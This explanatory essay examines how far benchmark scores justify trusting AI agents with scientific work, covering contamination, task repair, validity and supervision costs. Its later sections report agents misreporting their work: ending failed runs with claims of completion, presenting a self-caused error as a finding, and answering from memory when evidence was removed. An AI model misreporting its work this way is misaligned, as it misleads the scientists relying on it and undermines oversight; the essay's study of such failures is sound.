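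The right time limit depends on how soon a scientist needs the result. Two hours makes sense if it has to be ready for an afternoon meeting, but many analyses can run overnight. Buchanan and colleagues therefore plotted how many tasks agents solved as the time limit increased. They found that GLM 5.1 solved many tasks quickly, while some smaller models kept improving with more time but levelled off well below the leaders. A curve like this lets readers choose the limit that suits their own work and see which failures more time wouldn't fix.

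### Comparing agents with people

Terminal-Bench reports no human score for its science benchmark, so 68.1% could be above what a specialist would achieve or far below it. Each reference solution shows that its author could solve the task, but it can't replace a human score because the author had chosen the problem, knew the data and had no time limit.

A fair human baseline needs testers like those METR asks for, who know the field but not the task and have the same resources as the agent. The verifier that grades the agent should also grade their work. The testers also need enough time and a reason to try hard. People read and type more slowly than agents, so an equal time limit may be unfair to them. Many testers would instead choose a limit based on a normal working day.

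Finding the right people is the hard part of setting a human baseline. Terminal-Bench-Science includes tasks on the cosmic microwave background, tumour images from melanoma patients and cracks in mechanical parts. No scientist is an expert in all three, so a baseline would need dozens of specialists, each doing one or two tasks. It would measure their combined performance, and a single scientist who attempted all 70 tasks would do much worse. An agent that scored below this baseline could still be more useful to a small laboratory than any one colleague.

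Having one specialist attempt each task would give a usable average human score. If the specialists passed 80% of the 70 tasks, the standard error would be 4.8 points. They could also check the tasks for faults, so the makers wouldn't have to pay for a separate review. But the makers would have to record each first attempt before they repaired or dropped any tasks. If they kept only the tasks that the specialists had solved, the human score would necessarily be 100%. Difficulty filtering creates the opposite bias, because removing tasks that agents do well makes the comparison favour people.

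Agents and specialists can also be compared on cost. An Astra trial on Terminal-Bench-Science costs about $24, while a specialist who needs eight hours at $100 an hour costs $800, enough for more than 30 trials. That would be a very large advantage for the agent in Lean, where a checker can pick out a correct proof, but the advantage is much smaller when a specialist has to read 30 analyses to find the right one.

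A cheaper alternative is to describe the standard human work must meet and grade agents against it. Hong (2026) did this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Six models attempted tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. The result is easy to understand, but it depends on what the employer considers good work, and employees may not always meet that standard either.

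### Contamination and private tasks

All 70 tasks in version 0.1 are public, and the scientists who wrote them submitted them through GitHub before the release. Training data from the summer of 2026 may therefore include some of them, possibly with their reference solutions. There is no evidence that this explains Astra's score. Opus 5.5, from a different company, made a similar jump in the same month, and Astra also improved on other tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Tabbit gives Astra 57.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3%. Astra's gain on Terminal-Bench-Science was more than twice as large, but reviewers had chosen those tasks because Sol and Opus 5 did badly on them, which left a new model more room to improve.

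A test on new tasks would be more informative. OpenAI did something like this for ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity test on which one configuration of Astra scored 100%. Buntz reports that the company built an internal version from 20 software vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra succeeded in about 39% of attempts. The new vulnerabilities may have been harder, so contamination may not explain all of the difference. Even so, anyone who saw only the public score would have thought the model much more capable.

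A lower score on version 0.2 of Terminal-Bench-Science won't by itself show that Astra had seen the old tasks. Reviewers will calibrate the new tasks against stronger models, which will lower Astra's score even if it never saw an old task. The team would have learned more by keeping some tasks private in the first release, because those would have been selected in the same way as the public ones. The private set would need to be fairly large. If an agent scored 68% on 70 public tasks and 55% on 30 private ones, the standard error of the difference would be almost 11 points, so the 13-point gap could easily be chance.

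Private tasks are becoming common in other tests. According to the Korean summary of Hugging Face's guide, 60% of the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' index rests on private test sets or on questions whose answers the company withholds. Google DeepMind has also tried a "double-blind" test, in which secure hardware hides the questions from the model's owner and hides the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from the tester. This addresses a weakness of ordinary private tests, in which the tester usually has to send every question to the company that runs the model.

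Secrecy also excludes people who could find mistakes. Outsiders discovered the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read it. As a compromise, Ghosh and his co-authors suggest that makers protect the questions but publish the harness, the grading method and the reasons behind the tasks. Outsiders could then criticise the approach, but they still couldn't spot a wrong tolerance in a particular verifier.

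Outsiders can sometimes run such tests. In *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) used Hugging Face's servers to test six open models on Google's Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, which he describes as a private benchmark. The Korean summary cites a study in which 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one source. More independent runs would be useful, as the two scores for Fable 5.1 show.

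Another risk is that an agent with internet access may find the answer during the test. The Terminal-Bench team allows access in version 3.0 of its general benchmark but tells agents not to look for solutions to the specific task. The team calls this "surprisingly effective", though an agent could still ignore the instruction.

### Repairing and retiring tasks

A benchmark can get worse even if no one edits it. Buchanan and colleagues traced 12 of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to outside changes after release, such as updated software packages or altered web pages. The 12 included tasks on protein assembly and statistical sampling. Where possible, the maintainers removed the dependency or pinned it to one version. They also rerun the reference solutions, because a solution that stops passing is a clear warning that something has changed.

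Some repairs change scores a lot. In a task on outlining cells in microscope images, the instructions did not match the verifier, and no agent passed. After the repair, agents passed 53% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, some agents moved by as much as three places in the ranking, although the overall order stayed much the same. Someone choosing between two agents could easily pick the weaker one if one score came from before the repairs and the other from after.

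Version numbers prevent this if people quote them. Terminal-Bench gives each task its own version, and in its 3.0 release it also saves the files an agent produced and grades them in a separate container. The team can then choose the cheapest way to update a score:

| What changed in the task | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Reuse the old trials |
| Only the verifier | Grade the saved files again |
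| The instruction, data or environment | Run the agents again |

Repeating three Astra trials costs about $71 on average, while repeating the whole science benchmark costs about $5,000. Without saved files and separate versions, the cost of a full repeat would give maintainers a strong reason to leave small mistakes uncorrected.

Some tasks aren't worth repairing. Snorkel AI reports that the team dropped easy tasks when it moved to version 2.0 of the general benchmark. It also dropped a task that involved downloading a YouTube video, because the site's changing defences against bots made the result impossible to reproduce. Terminal-Bench also plans to retire science tasks if agents have saturated them or a review finds their instructions incomplete.

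Retiring solved tasks preserves the differences between the leading agents' scores. Claude Fable 5 was 4.9 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 12.7 points ahead on the harder version 3.0. But scores from different versions no longer measure the same thing. Suppose an agent solves 48 of 70 tasks, or about 69%. The makers then replace 30 of the tasks it solved with 30 new ones, of which it solves three. The agent now solves 21 of the 70 tasks and scores 30%, although its ability hasn't changed.

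To track progress over several years, a benchmark's makers could keep a fixed group of tasks in every version or run a few old models on each new version. The second method is more robust because agents will eventually solve every task in a fixed group, but it works only while companies keep their old models available.

### Inviting companies to improve on the test

The Terminal-Bench-Science team wants companies to improve their models on its tasks, whereas most test makers try to stop people from preparing for the exact questions. On the project's website, the team describes this as a loop that will speed up discovery. OpenAI listed Terminal-Bench-Science first among the benchmarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic used it to promote Fable 5.1.

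Whether this helps science depends on what the companies train on. In the Greenland task, the agent follows a written protocol to classify 40 lakes from satellite images. A model that had memorized the 40 answers would pass but be of no use to a glaciologist. It might get the same score as a model trained on thousands of other lakes, including some with cloudy or missing images, that could save the glaciologist weeks of work.

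The second kind of training also makes the score a less reliable measure, though less so than the first. The makers chose 70 tasks to represent a much larger range of work, but the score reflects that range only if agents are about as good at the rest of it. If companies concentrate on the kinds of work in the benchmark, the score will rise faster than agents' ability at other work. Ocean science and chemical engineering have one task each, so an agent could become excellent at those two tasks without improving at most of the work in either field.

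The invitation still seems worthwhile. Scientists who contribute a tedious job mainly want an agent that can do it, and they lose little if the job stops being a good test. Companies create a problem when they quote a score on public tasks as evidence of general scientific ability. With regular releases, a company could train on old tasks while testers judge its model on tasks that became public after its training ended. These newer tasks would often be few. If there were 20 and an agent solved half of them, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points, so the project would need either much larger releases or a permanent private set.

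## How far a score justifies trust in an agent

Suppose the astronomer has several hundred new spectra to process and reads that GPT-6 Astra passed 68.1% of its trials on Terminal-Bench-Science. Five things have to be true before that number is a good reason to rely on Astra:

| Step | What it means for the astronomer |
|---|---|
| The tasks are sound | A correct analysis passes the verifier and a wrong one fails |
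| The tasks represent the work | The benchmark includes jobs like measuring line widths, with similar faults in the data |
| Success carries over to new tasks | Astra does as well on the new spectra as on the benchmark's files |
| Failures are visible | When Astra gets a width wrong, it warns the astronomer or the mistake is easy to spot |
| The cost of undetected errors is acceptable | The wrong widths that slip through do less harm than Astra's help is worth |

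Expert authorship strengthens the first two steps, because an astronomer who writes a task knows that detectors saturate and what tolerance a colleague would accept. It does little for the third, because a model can still answer from memory even when the task is realistic and the answer key is correct. The last two are mostly outside a task writer's control. A verifier returns the same "fail" whether the agent reported a wrong width with a warning or with complete confidence, and the harm from a wrong width depends on what the astronomer uses it for.

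Together, the first three steps come close to what testing specialists call construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides the evidence for it into kinds that can be checked separately. Content validity means that the tasks cover the whole ability, not only the part that is easy to measure. Criterion validity means that scores agree with an outside result, such as performance in actual use. Scores should also correlate with scores on related tests but not unrelated ones.

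Terminal-Bench-Science, LifeSciBench and LabBench mostly offer content validity. Nearly all of LifeSciBench's validators rated its tasks realistic, for example, but their ratings can't show that a laboratory using the top-ranked model makes fewer mistakes. Meeting a checklist for benchmark makers doesn't show this either. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) works through one that covers task validity, grading validity and reporting quality. A benchmark could satisfy all three parts and still predict poorly how an agent will do in a laboratory.

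### What defenders and critics argue

Defenders of expert-written benchmarks can point out that scientists usually have much worse evidence, such as a company's demonstration or a colleague's anecdote. In a benchmark, people who do the work decide what counts as correct, every agent gets the same files, and a fluent explanation doesn't help an agent whose numbers are wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) want other kinds of test, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* they still describe automatically checked tests as objective, repeatable and cheap to scale.

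Some defenders also make a narrower claim than "this agent can do science". In *FrontierChallenge*, Su, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 97 scientific workflows whose goal, data and required outputs were fixed in advance. They argue that reliable execution is the basis for delegating work to anyone, because scientists need outputs that are reproducible and consistent with one another. An agent that fails at such workflows should not be left to choose its own tasks either.

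Su and colleagues also have evidence that their scores reflect good working habits. Model judges read the logs of 12 combinations of model and harness, without seeing the reference answers, and rated qualities such as how well each agent based its claims on what it had observed. Across the 12 combinations, these ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the share of tasks passed, as one would expect if agents pass by working carefully. The main judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, and the arbiter, Claude Opus 5, were also among the models tested, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with independent judges.

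Critics reply that research doesn't come in separate tasks. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that scientists explore many questions whose content depends on earlier answers, and that current benchmarks don't capture this structure. It also notes that models reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the images, and that CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench gave contradictory results although they were built in similar ways. Since these two benchmarks test nearly the same ability, the contradiction suggests that at least one of them is measuring something else.

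*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for mostly scoring an agent's output and ignoring how the agent produced it. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that research benchmarks are most concentrated in machine-learning engineering, where a program can score the work objectively, and notes that verification is weaker for generating ideas. The best tests therefore cover the part of research where scientists could most easily check an agent's work themselves.

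GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work across the economy, is critics' strongest example against relying on expert authorship. Hundreds of experts helped write its tasks. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts soon after the test came out, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. The article calls this approach to forecasting automation "fundamentally flawed".

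GDPval is weaker evidence against science benchmarks than it seems. Companies take years to reorganise around a new tool, so small economic effects don't prove that the models failed at the work. A more serious objection, which researchers have tested directly, is that success may not carry over to new data.

### Right answers that don't come from the data

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset, then asked an agent which gene in the dataset identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The correct answer was PECAM1. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing, answered PECAM1 anyway because it was "the only option left", and received full marks from the benchmark.

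They used 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells from the BAISBench benchmark. For each question, they made several versions of the data files. In one, they changed only irrelevant details, such as the order of the cells. In another, they removed the evidence for the answer, and in a third they reversed it, for example by moving a gene's activity to a different type of cell. Using a statistic they had chosen in advance, they confirmed that each change had the intended effect.

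An agent then earned credit for a correct answer only if it also did two other things. It had to change its answer, or say that the data couldn't settle the question, when the evidence was gone. It also had to follow the evidence to the new answer when the files pointed the other way. Zhang and Li call the result evidence-grounded accuracy. These are the figures for agents that ran on Claude models:

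| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct with the data | 95% |
| Correct without any data | 83% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 41% |

The second figure shows that the agents hardly needed the data, at least to answer these questions, so the first does not establish that they are excellent at analysing single-cell data. They could use the data, though. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. With the names visible, the agents had apparently sometimes relied on their knowledge of biology instead of the files.

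This matters most to a biologist with a surprising result. A gene that is active in an unexpected kind of cell may be the discovery, and an agent that falls back on the textbook will miss it. Some doubt is reasonable, and a good scientist who found PECAM1 active in the wrong cells would first suspect that someone had mixed up the samples. But the scientist would also mention the conflict, whereas an agent that reports only the textbook answer gives its user no reason to investigate.

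The results probably exaggerate the problem for workflow tasks, because the questions concerned well-known biology and most agents could reach an answer by ruling out the other options. In a workflow task, an agent can't recall the width of a line in an unpublished spectrum or produce a dozen consistent result files by elimination. The percentages are also rough because there were only 18 questions. Zhang and Li had to drop four of 22 suitable questions because the original data didn't support the official answer, which slightly weakens the first step of the argument too.

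Reading the agent's log is no complete solution. Zhang and Li point out that two agents could take exactly the same steps on the original files and still respond differently to changed ones, so no grader that sees only the original run can tell them apart. A second version of the data can. The astronomer could take the files behind the 0.20-nanometre line and artificially broaden the line by another 0.15 nanometres. For bell-shaped lines the correct width is then

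√(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25 nanometres.

An agent that still reports 0.20 isn't measuring the spectrum. Once the task exists, making such a copy takes little work, probably less than any other way to improve a data-analysis benchmark.

### Models with equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with performance in its own workplace. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the design of the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, research design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

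In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric's criteria. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easy criteria, and Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

Hong reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

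The index was a better guide to performance on Epoch's work in October, when Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were only three points apart on the index and tied on the work. Open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best Claude model's index score had risen from 169 to 174 by November. A newer version of Astra also scored higher on the index but still averaged 65% on Epoch's work. If the two rounds are comparable, Astra improved on benchmarks but not on Epoch's work.

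One reason for caution is that 11 tasks are very few. If the gap between two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to the next, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points, so a 17-point gap would be only a little more than two standard errors. Another reason is that Epoch's work involves no laboratory. The models' failure to pass any task also depends partly on which tasks were chosen, because Epoch had already removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, a small success for AI that the headline result leaves out.

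A larger gap appears in paid freelance work. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an agent's finished project with one that a professional was paid to produce. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 equalled or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two models were 0.3 points apart when each ran in its maker's own harness. Those Terminal-Bench scores would not have helped a buyer choose between the models for freelance projects. This isn't necessarily a fault in the benchmark, since freelance projects are very different from command-line tasks.

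The low percentages may not last. The best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the benchmark was released, and models newer than Fable 5 are now available.

### Good engineering and rejected research

Epoch's tasks are short compared with a research project. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a whole project and asked the people who had already done it to judge the result, a method they call a shadow evaluation. Two groups of AI researchers had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had not yet made them public. An agent received each paper's central question, but none of the findings, and had to write its own paper that such a conference would accept.

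The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on its model, computing credit, and web access. They handled all the engineering without human help. The original authors then reviewed the two papers as they would conference submissions and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The highest mark for any aspect was 3 out of 4, for one paper's originality.

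The agents' initial ideas were quite good and closely resembled those of the original authors. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also broke simple rules, such as the limit on the paper's length.

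A verifier that checked only whether the code ran and the files existed would have missed most of these failures. The result gives some support to critics of checkable tasks, but it comes from only two papers, both about AI, and better models have since replaced the ones tested. The team reran one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the choice of harness probably didn't cause them.

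Bias is unlikely to explain the human reviewers' rejections. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had themselves spent months on a different approach to the same question, either of which could have made them harsh. But the agents had repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which had no approach of their own to defend, and in dozens of rounds those reviewers never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers also raised many of the problems that the human reviewers found later, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

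Those AI reviews showed during the project that the papers weren't good enough, but the agents didn't act on them. A user who had seen the reviews would have known about the problem, and passing them on would take almost no effort. Such reviews aren't always reliable, though, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Unfinished work that agents call complete

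A pass rate doesn't show whether a user would have noticed the failures. Two agents that each pass 60 of 100 tasks have the same score, even if one warns its user about all 40 failures and the other about none. For a scientist who can't check everything, the first agent is far more useful.

*FrontierChallenge* has some of the best evidence on this question. In one of its tasks, the agent receives 18 microscope images of two groups of cells closing a gap, taken at three points in time. It has to measure the gap in each image, calculate how fast the cells moved and compare the groups. It must submit a script, two tables, two plots and a report, and it passes only if everything meets the requirements. The benchmark has 300 such workflows, of which 97 are public and the rest private.

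The best agents, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, each passed 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). With partial credit, they averaged 87.9 and 86.6 out of 100. In the electrochemistry and environment group, the highest average was 94.9, but no agent passed any of the six tasks. Work like this is especially hard to supervise because a set of files that is 95% right looks finished.

Su and colleagues then searched the final messages of ten models, all running in Claude Code, for words that suggest completion. This table gives the results, with the number of passing runs that used such words worked out from the published percentage:

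| | Final message suggests completion | No such language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 109 | 12 | 121 |
| Did not pass | 641 | 208 | 849 |
| Share that passed | 14.5% | 5.5% | 12.5% |

About three-quarters of the failed runs ended with a claim of completion. Such a claim should change a user's mind very little, since the chance that the work would pass was 12.5% overall and 14.5% when the agent claimed to have finished.

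These figures overstate any dishonesty by the agents. Many failed runs met nearly every requirement, and an agent may have had no way to know it had missed one. Word matching is also crude, because it would probably count "I completed the analysis but couldn't validate the last table" as completion language even though the sentence is an honest warning. The clearest evidence is that 61.2% of the runs that earned less than half of the points still ended with a claim of completion.

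Skimming the logs for error messages wouldn't help a scientist spot the failed runs either. At least one command or tool returned an error in 80.7% of failed runs and in 94.2% of successful ones. Presumably the agents that succeeded noticed the errors and fixed them. The study covers a single run per task and only one harness for this part of the analysis, so agents might write more candid messages in other harnesses.

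An agent can also report its own mistake as a discovery. In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. The experiment was complete and every file was in place, so the only way to notice the problem was to ask why so many answers were missing.

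Su and colleagues' ratings of the logs suggest this is a general weakness. They rated six working habits, and every combination of model and harness got its lowest or nearly lowest scores for recognising the limits of its work and reasoning about failure. Some newer benchmarks test such habits directly. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) separates tests of scientific outcomes from tests of the decisions behind them, including whether an agent trusts a tool's output and how it reports uncertainty. An agent that does well on both kinds of test is easier to work with than one with only a high pass rate.

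### Evidence that could supply the missing steps

More tasks of the same kind wouldn't say much about whether users notice failures or what the failures cost. Other kinds of evidence could:

| Evidence | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review by scientists who need the work | Whether success carries over to real jobs | Reviewers disagree, and their time is expensive |
| Controlled trials in laboratories | What relying on an agent gains and costs overall | The model may be out of date before the trial ends |
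| Logged use with error tracking | How often an agent fails at one laboratory's work | Plausible errors never reach the log |
| Reports of how often agents flag their failures | Whether failures are visible | An agent can score well by warning about everything |

Blind review works best if the reviewer has a use for the result. A laboratory could mix analyses by agents with analyses by colleagues, remove anything that shows who did each one, and ask the scientist who needs the work whether they would rely on it. Blind review of conference papers is a weaker test. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

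Reviewers in a laboratory should also record how long they spent on corrections, and the organisers could plant a few known errors to see how many the reviewers catch. This would test the reviewers as well as the agent, which is useful because the safety of a supervised agent depends on how attentive its supervisor is.

Controlled trials come closest to answering a laboratory director's question of whether scientists do better work with an agent. The director could randomly assign similar jobs to scientists with and without an agent, then compare how many usable results each group produced and how many errors turned up later. If one group made serious errors in 10% of jobs and the other in 5%, the trial would need about 430 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A trial that measured time saved could be much smaller, but the claim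 that agents save time is the one that least needs more evidence.

Researchers test an agent's predictions at the bench more often than they run a trial. According to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets. This result is evidence of ability that doesn't depend on an answer key. But it doesn't show how a scientist would have done with the same budget and other software, so we can't tell from it how much the model added.

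Very few systems have got even that far. Pham and Hy (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, reviewed 109 agents and similar systems for biological data. They use a ladder of five stages, each of which requires the ones below it: an illustrative output, a demonstrated run, a computation that someone else can repeat, a computation that has been scientifically evaluated, and a new test in the physical world. They found that planning and running analyses had advanced faster than repeatability, outside validation and physical tests.

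A good benchmark score gets an agent to the fourth stage of this ladder at most, and only if the makers keep enough records for someone to repeat the run. Pham and Hy also apply each stage to one use of a system, not to the whole system, so an agent may deserve trust for aligning DNA sequences but not for interpreting them.

For a single laboratory, logged use is the most practical option. User complaints aren't enough, because users report only the errors they notice and miss the dangerous ones, which look correct. Someone has to check a random sample of the agent's work from scratch. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checked jobs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and n = 60, that chance is just under 5%. So 60 checks without an error are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. Equally good evidence that it is below 1% takes about 300.

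Companies and benchmark makers could publish figures on how often agents flag their own failures almost immediately. GPT-6 Astra failed 67 of its 210 trials on Terminal-Bench-Science. Reading the final messages from those 67 trials, at ten minutes each, would take about 11 hours, and paying for that time would be a small expense next to the roughly $5,000 that the trials cost. The published figures should also include the share of successful trials with a warning, because an agent that attached "please verify these results" to everything would flag 100% of its failures without helping the user tell which results were wrong.

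### Supervised help and unsupervised work

The score an agent needs depends on what happens after it fails. OpenAI's protein designs worked about 11% of the time, which would be a very low score on most benchmarks. But the laboratory tested every protein, so it caught each failure, and a few good binders can justify a few hundred tests. An agent that writes correct statistical analyses 90% of the time may do more harm if nobody checks them and a clinical team acts on the incorrect ones.

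A rough calculation shows how the decision changes with the cost of an error. Suppose an agent gets 68% of jobs right and costs $24 per job, about what Astra cost per trial on Terminal-Bench-Science. A specialist would charge $800 to do the job. Left alone, the agent admits to a quarter of its failures, and the specialist redoes those jobs. If a scientist supervises, checking takes two hours at $100 an hour and catches 90% of the failures, which the specialist then redoes. The average cost per job, including the harm from errors that nobody catches, is:

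| Harm from one undetected error | Agent alone | Agent with supervision | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $328 | $486 | $800 |
| $10,000 | $2,488 | $774 | $800 |
| $100,000 | $24,088 | $3,654 | $800 |

With the same score, the agent is the best choice without supervision in the first row, narrowly the best choice with supervision in the second, and a bad choice in the third. Only the success rate and the agent's cost per job came from the benchmark. The other numbers in the calculation, including how many failures the agent admits and how many the scientist catches, have to come from elsewhere, and they have a large effect on the result. In the second row, for example, supervision would cost nearly $2,000 per job if checking caught only half of the failures.

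The table overstates the specialist's reliability, because specialists also make mistakes. The 68% is also uncertain. Difficulty filtering makes the benchmark harder than much ordinary work, but the astronomer's own data may contain problems that no task writer thought of. The general pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures, though. Letting an agent work unsupervised makes sense when its errors would do little harm or when something else, such as a proof checker or a later experiment, will reveal them. Using an agent under supervision makes sense for a much wider range of jobs, provided that checking the work is much faster than doing it.

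That condition often fails in research. A scientist can check a fitted line in a minute with a plot, but may have to go through all the samples again to check whether an agent excluded the right ones. Supervision also tends to weaken as the agent succeeds. A scientist who has approved 50 correct analyses in a row may only glance at the next one, so the work becomes unsupervised without anyone deciding that it should.

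A laboratory can therefore sensibly start by supervising all of an agent's work, then stop supervising each kind of job once random checks of that kind have gone well. The results of those checks apply only to the model and harness that were tested. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra was in use by November, sooner than many laboratories could complete 60 careful checks. The astronomer could keep 20 or 30 old spectra with known widths and have the agent measure them again after each update. This would quickly reveal a large drop in quality, but would probably miss a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5%.
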